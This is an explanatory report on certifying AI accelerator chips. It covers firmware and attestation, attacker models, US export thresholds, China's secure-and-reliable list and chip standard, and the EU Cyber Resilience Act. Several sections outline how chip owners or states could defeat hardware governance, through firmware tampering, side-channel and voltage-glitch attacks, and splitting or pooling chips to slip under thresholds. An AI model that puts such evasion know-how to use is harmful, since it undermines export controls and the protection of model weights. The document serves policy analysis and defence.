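# Testing and certifying AI chips: hardware rules for AI safety

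## AI accelerators and how products are certified

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). Developers train models on these chips, often using thousands at once, and then run the trained models on them. The term also covers the chip's memory and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip and that the maker can update after sale.

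Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product meets stated requirements. Radio transmitters need one in the United States. No general safety certificate exists for AI accelerators, but there are partial schemes. The standard ISO 26262 covers chips in cars, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for digital products in general, and China has a list of assessed chips. Other schemes cover only a component. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity’s PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* reported that the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, had recognised a security review of PUFrt, a protective component for use inside larger chips. An outside firm, Tetrel Security, did the review and found two minor weaknesses. The result applies only to PUFrt and doesn't show how secure the surrounding chip is.

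### The parts of an accelerator

Most of an accelerator's silicon goes to compute units, which multiply and add large grids of numbers in parallel. NVIDIA says its 2026 Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, with 224 compute units. Each unit contains circuits that multiply matrices in very low-precision number formats, which save time and power. Testers want to know whether every unit multiplies correctly at every temperature and voltage the maker allows, because one bad unit can spoil a calculation while the rest of the chip works normally.

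The numbers are stored in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Rubin has up to 288 gigabytes of it and can move up to 22 terabytes per second in and out. When memory cells fail, GPUs are designed to take the bad row out of use and confine the damage to the program that hit the fault. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips in service, found that these measures make the memory more resilient. When confinement failed, however, errors came in bursts and persisted.

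Links connect the chips to one another and to the host computer. The largest Rubin system has 72 GPUs, each exchanging 3.6 terabytes per second with the others over NVLink, NVIDIA's own link. *Story of Two GPUs* reports 2,987 NVLink errors, about one every seven hours across the installation, even though the links check data and resend it when it arrives damaged. About 14% of these errors affected two or more GPUs. A laboratory that tests a single chip on a bench will not see such faults.

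Over 99% of the 63,253 errors in the study were memory errors that escaped confinement, faults in the unit that manages memory addresses, link errors or timeouts of a control processor. Few came from the compute units, but this is weak evidence that those units work correctly, because the study could count only errors that were detected. Faulty hardware can also produce a wrong result without any error signal, a failure that engineers call silent data corruption.

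The control processor in that list runs firmware. The H100 has several small processors of this kind alongside its compute units, and if the one that manages the chip's resources stops responding, the operator has to reset the GPU or restart the machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how these processors start. A security processor starts first, once a program in read-only memory has checked its firmware. The driver, a program on the host computer, then supplies two more pieces of firmware, both signed by NVIDIA. The security processor checks the signature on one and lets it run, and that code checks the other before the management processor starts. Because the firmware usually comes with driver releases, a chip in a data centre may run different code from the chip that a laboratory tested.

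NVIDIA has published little about this. Gu and colleagues had to intercept the traffic between the driver and the chip and compare it with NVIDIA's patents, and they still could not determine which of two processors signs the chip's reports about itself. An outside laboratory would have the same difficulty without the manufacturer's help.

A chain of checks begins at the root of trust, the small protected part of a chip that holds its keys and checks all other code but is not itself checked by anything. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that a root in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but the maker cannot easily repair it after sale, so designers should keep it small and simple. What the root must protect depends on its job. To refuse unsigned firmware, a chip needs only the maker's public key, which anyone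 may read but nobody may overwrite. A chip that signs reports about itself needs a private key, which must stay secret because anyone who extracts it can forge the reports.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the code it is running. Gu and colleagues describe how this works on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret into the chip, which combines the secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key. A customer's checking program follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU up to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then requests the attestation report, which holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or a setting, and compares these hashes with reference values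 that NVIDIA publishes. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the chip is running code NVIDIA has approved, though that code may still contain faults. The customer also still depends on NVIDIA for the keys, the certificates and the reference values.

Confidential computing is hardware isolation that keeps data and code hidden from the machine's operator. For example, when a hospital rents a machine from a cloud company, the processor encrypts the memory of the hospital's virtual machine with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with the H100 generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how systems with the later Blackwell GPUs encrypt the path from processor to GPU and the links between GPUs, and how the GPU releases its session keys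 only after the attestation check has succeeded. Data must still be unencrypted inside the GPU while the chip works on it, the operator can still switch the machine off, and attacks that open up the chip package are out of scope. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, adds that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the host processor as well as the GPU. A certificate requirement that a chip support confidential computing is therefore too loose unless it also specifies the attacker.

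### From requirement to certificate

The general vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and their ISO/IEC 17000 series. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. (The series also contains the word "attestation", for the issue of any statement of conformity. That has nothing to do with a chip's signed report.)

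Certification starts with a requirement, which can be written as a performance standard or a design standard. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, illustrate the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out a steel pipe that would work just as well. They prefer performance standards where possible. For a chip, "must refuse to start firmware without a valid signature" would be a performance requirement, while a rule that every chip must contain a particular model of security processor would be a design requirement. The requirement also has to cover everything that matters to the goal. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety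 of the cord but not the heating element.

A test method specifies how to measure a property so that different laboratories can get comparable results. The laboratory's job is only to follow the method and report its data. The certifier reviews the evidence, decides whether the product meets the requirements, and issues the certificate, which covers a stated range of products and characteristics. An accreditor examines whether laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial, and accreditors can assess one another. The rules for this whole process form a scheme, whose owner may be a regulator, a trade association, a purchasing agency or the certifier itself.

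Production continues after certification, so many schemes include surveillance, in which the certifier repeats some of the checks at intervals. Under the US Federal Communications Commission's rules for radio transmitters, private certifiers take samples from the supplier or the market, retest them and report to the commission every year.

Not every product goes through all of this. A maker can issue its own declaration of conformity, and many do. The main routes differ in who makes the judgement and how far it reaches:

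| Route | Who judges | Basis | Reach | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The maker | Tests, inspections or audits by the maker or on its behalf | The products that the maker names | ISO/IEC 17050 |
| Inspection | Maker, buyer or independent body | Examination, often with professional judgement | Generally only the items or the batch examined | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Certification | Independent certifier | Review of test, inspection or audit results | Often continuing production, with surveillance | ISO/IEC 17065 |

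Any of these routes can use test results, and ISO/IEC 17025 sets the competence requirements for the laboratories that produce them. Even a good test report from a respected laboratory is not a certificate, because no certifier has reviewed it and decided whether to certify the product.

Only an independent third party can certify a product. ISO/IEC defines the first party as the one that provides the product, the second party as one with an interest in using it, and the third party as one with neither role. A consultant whom the maker hires and controls counts as the first party. A cloud company that tests the accelerators it buys is a second party, so it cannot certify them, however thorough its tests.

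Carnahan and Phelps consider a declaration suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) recommends third-party testing where the risks of non-compliance are high. By these criteria, the choice for accelerators depends on their use, since the same chip may generate images in one data centre and hold the weights of a dangerous model in another. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a statement of conformity, even from a third party, gives no legal guarantee by itself.

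Kuch and Kirmes, two specialists at Germany's national accreditation body, conclude in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place. In their account, laboratories can test an AI system's hardware and inspectors can examine it, while a certificate applies to the system as a whole. They find gaps in specific certification schemes and in agreed test methods with measurable thresholds. Their examples of missing methods concern data and models, but accelerators have much the same problem. A certifier could certify a chip under ISO/IEC 17065 as readily as a household appliance if there were a general list of safety requirements to check it against.

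### What a chip standard could cover

Such a list could draw on four groups of properties. The groups need different tests, and a chip can do well in one and badly in another.

Correct computation means that the chip returns the right result, just as a shop scale should show one kilogram when one kilogram lies on it. A standard might cap the rate of silent data corruption or require the chip to test itself in service. NVIDIA says that Rubin can already run health checks during idle moments without interrupting work.

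Functional safety concerns what happens when a part fails. An electric kettle that switches itself off when it boils dry is functionally safe, even if its temperature display is wrong. For a chip, functional safety depends as much on the surrounding machine as on the chip itself. A chip in a car can make an error and still be functionally safe if the error is detected in time and the car can stop or hand over to a backup.

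Security is resistance to deliberate attack. Statistics of random failure are little help in assessing it, because attackers do not act at random. Thiergart and colleagues ask for accelerators with a root of trust, memory isolation controlled by the accelerator itself, encrypted links, protection against physical tampering, and a check that only authorised code runs. They judge that current commercial chips fall short, and warn that such features take years to develop.

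Some chip functions let someone other than the operator verify or limit how the chip is used, much as a prepaid electricity meter measures consumption and cuts off the supply when the credit runs out. Policy writers call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. One example is location verification, which checks that a chip is where it is supposed to be. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), describes a proposal for chips whose rules several parties could jointly update over a secure channel, without new hardware.

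Some of the hardware needed for a usage meter already exists. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power. But NVIDIA built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined opponent. That opponent may well be the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and unlimited time. A certificate for a usage meter would therefore give little assurance unless the same chip had also passed a security test with its owner as the attacker.

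## Deciding what a scheme is for and which chips it covers

Before a laboratory can test anything, the designer of a certification scheme has to decide what the certificate is for, which attackers the chip should withstand, which chips need a certificate, and what exactly counts as the certified product. The purpose comes first, because the other choices depend on it. Five purposes are plausible for AI accelerators, and each needs a different mix of properties:

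| Purpose | Correct computation | Functional safety | Security | Functions that verify or limit use | Main opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe machines | Essential | Essential | Essential | No | Outside attackers |
| Dependable data centres | Essential | Partly | Partly | No | None (random faults) |
| Protection of model weights | No | No | Essential | No | Thieves, including states |
| Export control | No | No | Only with location checks | Optional | Buyers and resellers |
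| Checking an international agreement | Partly | No | Essential | Essential | The state that holds the chips |

In a car or a robot, a wrong or late result can injure someone, so the chip must compute correctly, be functionally safe, and be secure enough that an outsider cannot deliberately make it fail. In a data centre, a failed chip usually wastes only time and money, so the operator mainly wants correct results and faults that stay contained.

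Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them depends almost entirely on security, since a chip that sometimes multiplies wrongly can still keep the weights confidential. US export control currently requires none of these properties and depends on how fast a chip is and who will use it. Security would matter for export control only if regulators began to rely on chips to report their own location.

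Verifying an international agreement places the greatest demands on a chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of large computing clusters follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. One check is to rerun part of a declared job and compare the results, so a faulty chip could make an honest state appear to be cheating. Security features in the chips are one of six approaches in the study. Others use network taps or power sensors outside the chip, which engineers could add to hardware already in service. A certification scheme for a treaty might therefore cover those devices and leave the chips as they are.

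Purposes can also conflict. Having a chip stop working when its licence expires may suit an export regime, but it would add a new way for a moving car to fail.

### Choosing the attacker

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. One is a commercial firm that wants to avoid licence costs or reporting duties and mostly attacks through software. It may change the firmware where start-up checks are weak, disguise its workload, or exploit a flaw in the code that validates licences. Signed firmware and a root of trust can in principle stop these attacks.

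A well-funded non-state group can also attack the hardware. It can use tools that anyone can buy to work out a secret key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or to disturb the supply voltage at the right instant so that a check gives the wrong answer. Ansari doubts that every proposed safeguard could resist such attacks. One design spreads thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip. Each has about 40,000 transistors, which seems barely enough to include the countermeasures that smartcards need.

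A state's laboratories can strip the package off a chip, probe its wires and re-route its circuits with a focused ion beam. The H100's protections, which NVIDIA designed for cloud customers who share machines, offer little defense against these attacks.

Ansari nevertheless argues that a governance scheme should not demand chips that nobody can break into. Attacks of this kind work on one chip at a time, so altering thousands would be uneconomic even for a state. For firms and non-state groups, it is enough if cheating costs more than compliance. For states, it is enough if their chips are tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can later find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with site inspections, surveillance and satellite images. Diversion remains possible under this system, but it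 is likely to be discovered. With chips, the evidence could be damage visible in a cross-section, or an inconsistency in a register, such as one chip's identity appearing in two places.

Tamper evidence is a good standard for agreements between states, where fear of discovery can deter cheating. It is a poor standard for protecting model weights, because a broken seal may show the owner that the weights were taken but doesn't bring them back. A scheme to protect weights therefore has to require tamper resistance. Tamper evidence also depends on inspectors being allowed to open chips, and the IAEA works only with the consent of the states it inspects. It also does little against a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, because the chip leaves the factory already altered. Ansari considers such backdoors the more serious threat from states, since a single change can affect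 a whole production run.

### What the choice of attacker does to testing

If the scheme is meant to resist a commercial firm, a laboratory can work through the chip's normal interfaces. It tries to load unsigned or outdated firmware, looks for flaws in the licence check, and returns the samples intact. If the attacker is a non-state group, the laboratory also needs equipment to record power use and emissions, and specialists who know how to extract keys. If the attacker is a state, the laboratory has to cut chips open.

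Destructive tests can cover only a sample. If a state has altered one chip in a hundred, a laboratory must open about 300 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If one chip in ten is altered, 29 are enough. A backdoor added at the factory may be in every chip, so a single sample would contain it, but the laboratory would still have to recognise it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, namely how to check whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes its design.

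Inspecting the chips alone may not be enough either. Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level framework for AI audits, in which the highest level combines destructive tests of hardware samples with short-notice visits and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues judged that level not yet feasible.

US law already requires a much lighter test. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls, used to refuse licences by default for advanced AI chips bound for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of some applications, provided that an independent laboratory checks every shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the deal. It tests a representative sample to confirm that the chips' speed, memory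 and links do not exceed what the exporter declared. This can catch a false specification, but the laboratory does not have to try attacking the chip.

### Bringing chips into scope

A scheme can select chips by intended use or by performance. Intended use is the natural criterion when the goal is to make machines safe, because a slow chip that controls a car's brakes matters more than a fast one in a games console. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sorts products by function. But intended use depends largely on the maker's description, and buyers may use the chip for something else. Performance is easier to check, and US export controls rely mainly on it.

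The US measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Datasheet rates usually include this doubling already, so they can be multiplied directly by the bit length. For example, a chip advertised at 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. "Dense" means that the chip processes every number in a grid. Makers may also quote a higher rate for sparse grids, where the chip can skip zeros, but that rate doesn't count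 under the rule. If a chip supports several number formats, the format with the highest TPP counts.

A chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon made with modern (non-planar) transistors. A second category covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips, those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, or a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. The example chip's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

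These thresholds were still current in December 2026. A new rule took effect in November, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists no changes to them. Exports to China and Macau now also face upper limits, because case-by-case review covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives NVIDIA's H200 as an example. A chip with a TPP of 15,800 is fast enough to need a licence and has some chance of getting one if its memory bandwidth is under the limit. Rubin's memory bandwidth is more than three times the limit, so it has no chance of getting a licence under this policy.

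### How a performance line fails

Any performance threshold gives chipmakers a reason to design chips that fall just below it. The United States set its first threshold in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised it because some chips below the threshold were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The revision also introduced TPP, after companies had complained that the old measure could be calculated in several ways.

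The same revision added performance density, which stops makers from avoiding the limits by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose the example chip has 800 square millimetres of logic silicon and its maker splits it into four chips of 200. Each then has a TPP of 3,956, which is under 4,800, but its density is still 19.8. Each small chip would need more than 668 square millimetres to fall outside the strictest category, and almost 2,500, three times the area of the original chip, to fall outside the second as well.

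Buyers can also get around the rule by combining exempt chips. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. Four such chips with a TPP of 4,799 each have a total TPP of 19,196, more than the example chip. Slow links between them may waste some of that capacity, but developers are getting better at training over such links. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

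Customers could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Since 2009 the agency had held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows this gap, which is its stated aim in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 of the example chips) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that work as a unified whole count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between linked sites.

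A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. Chips get faster, so a threshold that once covered only the best accelerators begins to cover ordinary products. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the exemption for chips outside data centres to limit this effect. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less computation, which makes chips below the threshold more useful. Regulators can respond by revising the threshold often, and *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a trade bulletin, cited press reports that updates would come at least once a year.

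Another answer is to write the changes into the rule in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this in 2025 for factories that make or package chips for other companies and may not know a design's TPP. These factories had to presume that an advanced chip was in the strictest category, but could rebut this by showing that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A certification scheme could schedule increases in its TPP threshold in the same way, though its designers would have to guess how fast chips will improve.

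### What exactly to certify

A scheme could certify a die (a single piece of silicon), a card with the processor and its memory, a whole server, or a specific combination of hardware and firmware.

A certificate for the die suits tests of the compute units, but it would leave out the memory and the links between chips, where most of the errors recorded in *Story of Two GPUs* arose. A certificate for the card would also cover the memory, and one for the server would add the host processor and the links. The server is therefore the better unit if the aim is dependable data centres, but it would require more certificates because the same GPU can go into many different servers.

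For security, the certificate has to cover the firmware too. It should name the hardware revision, firmware version and settings that the laboratory tested, because a chip that resists attack with one firmware version may be vulnerable with the next. A customer could then use attestation to check that a chip in service matches its certificate. However, every update produces a combination that the laboratory has not tested.

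Even a certificate for performance may need this precision. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, so it evidently does not assume that a model name identifies a fixed product. Firmware could also hold a chip below its full speed until a later version lifts the limit. The TPP formula should cover such a chip because it uses the theoretical maximum, but the rule takes that maximum from the highest figure in the maker's own literature. A laboratory that tests the chip only with the firmware it arrives with could miss its full speed.

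## Choosing the legal form: the schemes that exist

A government that wants AI accelerators to have certain properties can ban the sale of chips that lack them, decline to buy such chips itself, make export licences depend on a test, or ask manufacturers to comply voluntarily. By December 2026, China, the European Union and the United States had tried all four between them. The legal form determines who tests the chips and which sales are affected. It also influences what the testers look for, because a state buying chips for its own ministries has different concerns from one trying to keep fast chips from a rival.

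### China's procurement list

On May 26, 2026, two Chinese state bodies published a list of nine AI chips that had passed a "secure and reliable" assessment. The bodies were the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which leads the programme, and the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) reports that the chips come from seven makers. Huawei has two (the Ascend 310 and 910), as does Alibaba (the Zhenwu M530 and M890), while Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads have one each. All nine passed at Level I, the lowest of three levels, and the result is valid for three years.

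The programme produced its first results in December 2023, for central processors, operating systems and databases, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* notes that the May notice was the first with a separate category for AI training and inference chips. Another notice was out by September 21, when a processor maker announced in PR Newswire's *兆芯开胜KH-50000服务器CPU成功通过国家安全可靠Ⅱ级测评* (2026) that its server processor had passed. 陶 (2026), in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位*, an analysis for the Chinese technology site IT168, found two more AI chips in that notice: Huawei's Ascend 950 at Level II, and the M100 from Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin at Level I. The two rounds cover eleven AI chips from eight makers. None has reached Level III, although three central processors have.

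MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) gives the criteria as core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability. The assessors apply them to the developer as well as the product, and to the product's whole life, from design and manufacture to supply and maintenance. For Level III, 陶 lists five matters:

- whether the key steps of design, development and production take place in China
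- whether the maker respects intellectual property
- whether it can keep up supply
- whether it has disclosed known risks
- how it maintains the product after sale

No laboratory could measure most of these requirements on a chip. Assessors need contracts, production records and visits to suppliers to check them. For example, Hygon's C86-4G, a central processor at Level II, uses the x86 instruction set under licence, and x86 comes from the American company Intel. 陶 wonders whether such a design could pass the stricter Level III check on domestic work, which doesn't test how well the processor resists an attacker.

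The testing rules also seem to have changed during the year. In May, World Trade Scanner referred to version 3.0 of the requirements, while 陶 based the October analysis on version 4.0 of the guide, so two chips at Level I may have passed somewhat different assessments. It is also not always clear which chip passed, because Huawei has sold several versions of the Ascend 910 and the press reports of the May notice give only the family name.

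### A Chinese standard with real tests

China also has a more technical document, *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), a voluntary standard for data-centre accelerators from the Cybersecurity Association of China (中国网络空间安全协会). It took effect on May 28, 2026, two days after the list came out. Its drafters meant it as a reference for certification in general, but neither the standard nor the press reports on the list mention a connection between the standard and the list.

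The standard has 19 clauses in seven areas: hardware, interfaces, firmware, secure storage, cryptography, fault detection and data protection. A chip has to meet 11 of them to conform. For example, it needs a unique identifier and debugging ports that the maker can close, and its firmware must be free of serious flaws that have been public for more than six months. The other eight are recommendations, and the maker chooses whether the laboratory tests them.

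Each clause has a test. To see whether a chip can recover damaged firmware, the laboratory cuts the power during an update and checks whether the chip restores itself and starts. To see whether it refuses old firmware, the laboratory builds a version with a lower number and tries to install it. Two of the recommended tests take much more work. In one, the laboratory records the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions at least 100,000 times while the chip uses its root key, and looks for traces of the key. In the other, it tries at least 10,000 times to get past the start-up checks by disturbing the voltage, clock frequency or temperature. The maker has to supply exact timing signals for both, so the laboratory has better conditions than most real attackers would.

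Other tests are mostly paperwork. For cryptography, the laboratory only asks to see a certificate from the national testing centre for commercial cryptography, and for the unique identifier it accepts a document from the maker.

The standard only recommends checking the firmware at start-up. All three of its clauses on data protection, which cover a hardware root key, encryption of models and data, and an isolated environment for computing on them, are also only recommendations. A chip can therefore conform while running altered firmware and leaving model weights exposed in its memory. A scheme meant to protect weights would have to make these clauses compulsory. The standard also has no clause on correct computation. Its fault-detection clause covers only power loss, broken links and damaged firmware, so a chip that makes multiplication errors without reporting them would pass.

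Digital Policy Alert's *China* reports that TC260, the government's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has since adopted a practice guide on AI chips, in January 2026. The guide covers the same seven areas and sorts its requirements into a basic and an enhanced level. A ministry that handles secrets could insist on the enhanced level without every other buyer having to do the same.

### What a place on the list is worth

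Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* calls the list a de facto procurement catalogue for government agencies, central state-owned enterprises and others that take part in Xinchuang. Xinchuang is a long-running campaign to replace foreign hardware and software in sensitive systems. According to World Trade Scanner, it gathered pace in government purchasing around 2020 and spread to finance, energy and telecommunications after 2022. Buyers in these sectors often require a formal certificate or a catalogue entry, so a listed chip can compete for tenders that may be closed to other chips.

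The list matters much less in the larger commercial market. Cloud companies are expected to drive that market, and they choose chips by availability, performance, software compatibility and total cost.

Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip makers, was missing from the May round, as were Enflame and Kunlunxin. Their absence doesn't mean that their chips failed. An anonymous source quoted by World Trade Scanner said that each company decides whether to submit a product, because chips are aimed at different markets. Kunlunxin appeared in the next round. Cambricon was already on a separate state procurement list from December 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that it aims to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Cambricon and Enflame also helped to draft the Cybersecurity Association's standard.

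There is good evidence that the list is a tool of industrial policy. Every chip on it has a Chinese designer, the top level rewards domestic production, and the campaign it serves exists to replace foreign suppliers. The DIGITIMES commentary *China's AI chip certification becomes new market gatekeeper* describes the list as an emerging gatekeeping system for AI computing. But a secure supply is also a real security concern for a Chinese ministry. The United States has repeatedly cut off exports of advanced chips, and a foreign maker could alter the firmware it supplies or stop supplying it.

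Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the technical part is. The notices name the chips that passed and their levels, but without the number of chips that failed or the test reports, a Level I result could mean a thorough examination or a light one. The assessors also belong to the state that will buy the chips, so under the ISO/IEC definitions they look more like a second party than an independent third party. A foreign buyer who wanted to know whether an Ascend 910 protects model weights would learn very little from its place on the list.

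### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, makes its requirements a condition of sale for hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network, whoever the buyer is. It covers components sold separately, so accelerators are within its scope. The main duties apply from December 11, 2027. A maker that then breaks the essential requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can have the product withdrawn.

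The essential requirements are performance standards as Carnahan and Phelps describe them. A product must reach the market with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must be able to receive security updates, keep out unauthorised users, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and expose as little as possible to attack. Thirteen such requirements apply to the product, and a further set covers how the maker handles vulnerabilities, including duties that continue after the sale.

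The act does not specify which attacker a product must withstand. The maker assesses the risks from the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, and the thirteen requirements apply only to the extent that this assessment shows they are relevant. NVIDIA excludes attacks that open the chip package from the threats its confidential computing covers, and a maker could argue that data centres' guards and locked doors justify the same exclusion here. That may be reasonable for ordinary cloud use, but it leaves out the most important attack on a chip that holds weights a state wants to steal.

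How much outside scrutiny a product gets depends on its class:

| Class | Chips in it | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Default | All chips outside the listed categories | The maker |
| Important, Class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, application-specific chips and programmable chips "with security-related functionalities" | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent; otherwise an outside body |
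| Important, Class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards and similar secure elements | An outside body; the European Commission can make certification compulsory |

The outside body is a "notified body", a certifier that a member state has approved for this work. It can examine the design and a sample of the product, or approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system.

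It is not entirely clear whether data-centre accelerators belong in Class I. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392 describes a microprocessor in this class, roughly, as an integrated circuit that performs central processing, relies on external memory and peripherals, and has security functions such as encryption, secure key storage or a trusted execution environment. NVIDIA's H100 has such security functions, but in a server the host processor does the central processing and the GPU works for it. Google's TPU, designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, fits more easily into a separate category for application-specific chips. Both categories are in Class I, so it doesn't matter which of the two a chip belongs to, but a GPU maker could still argue that its product belongs to neither.

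NVIDIA could also argue from the form in which it sells its accelerators, which is mostly as modules, cards and whole servers. Under the act, a product does not move into a higher class merely because it contains a component from that class. If the server is the product, it might stay in the default class, where the maker does its own assessment, even though the chip inside would be in Class I if sold alone. The better reading is probably that a bare accelerator with a root of trust and confidential computing is in Class I, and that the class of cards and servers is open until the Commission or a court settles it.

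The classes may also discourage tamper resistance, which governance proposals rely on. Adding it to a chip that counts as a microprocessor could move the chip from Class I to Class II, and the maker would lose the option of self-assessment.

Self-assessment of a Class I product depends on standards. The Commission asked the European standards organisations to deliver those for the listed product categories by October 30, 2026, a little over thirteen months before the main duties begin. A harmonised standard has legal effect only once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. Until a suitable standard reaches that stage, the maker needs an outside body or an accepted certification scheme. The rules for approving outside bodies have applied since June 11, 2026, and makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11.

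However the classes turn out, the act leaves a large gap because it covers only products that companies supply on the EU market. A TPU that Google builds for itself, installs in its own data centre and rents out by the hour probably never enters that market in the legal sense, so customers would use the chip without the protection of the act's product rules.

### Testing as a condition of a US export licence

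US law has the strictest rule on who may test and the narrowest test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on chips for China, an independent laboratory in the United States looks for chips that are better than the exporter declared, whereas laboratories normally look for products that fall short of their specification. An unreliable chip with weak firmware would pass easily, and a very secure one would fail if its memory were too fast. The test serves its purpose, but it does not make the machines that will contain the chips any safer.

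The rule's other conditions concern the sale rather than the chip. The exporter has to show that US customers can get enough of the product and that the order will not take factory capacity away from them. The total processing performance of the product sent to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The Chinese buyer needs procedures for screening its own customers. The agency can still refuse an application even if the chip has a good test result.

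Testing on US soil also makes the chips subject to a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to pass through US customs to reach the laboratory. In the same month, President Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for chips that stay in the US for uses such as American data centres. A laboratory in Taiwan could measure memory bandwidth just as well, but testing the chips there would not make them subject to the tariff.

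The licence requirement still gives the rule unusual force. A maker can ignore a voluntary standard or dispute its class under the EU act, but it cannot lawfully ship these chips to China without a licence. If the United States wanted exported chips to have a secure start-up process or a working location check, which is the concern of the Chip Security Act, it could make passing a test for them a condition of the same licence. The licence gives the United States leverage only over exports, and only while the buyer still wants the American chip.

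### Voluntary commitments and reviews

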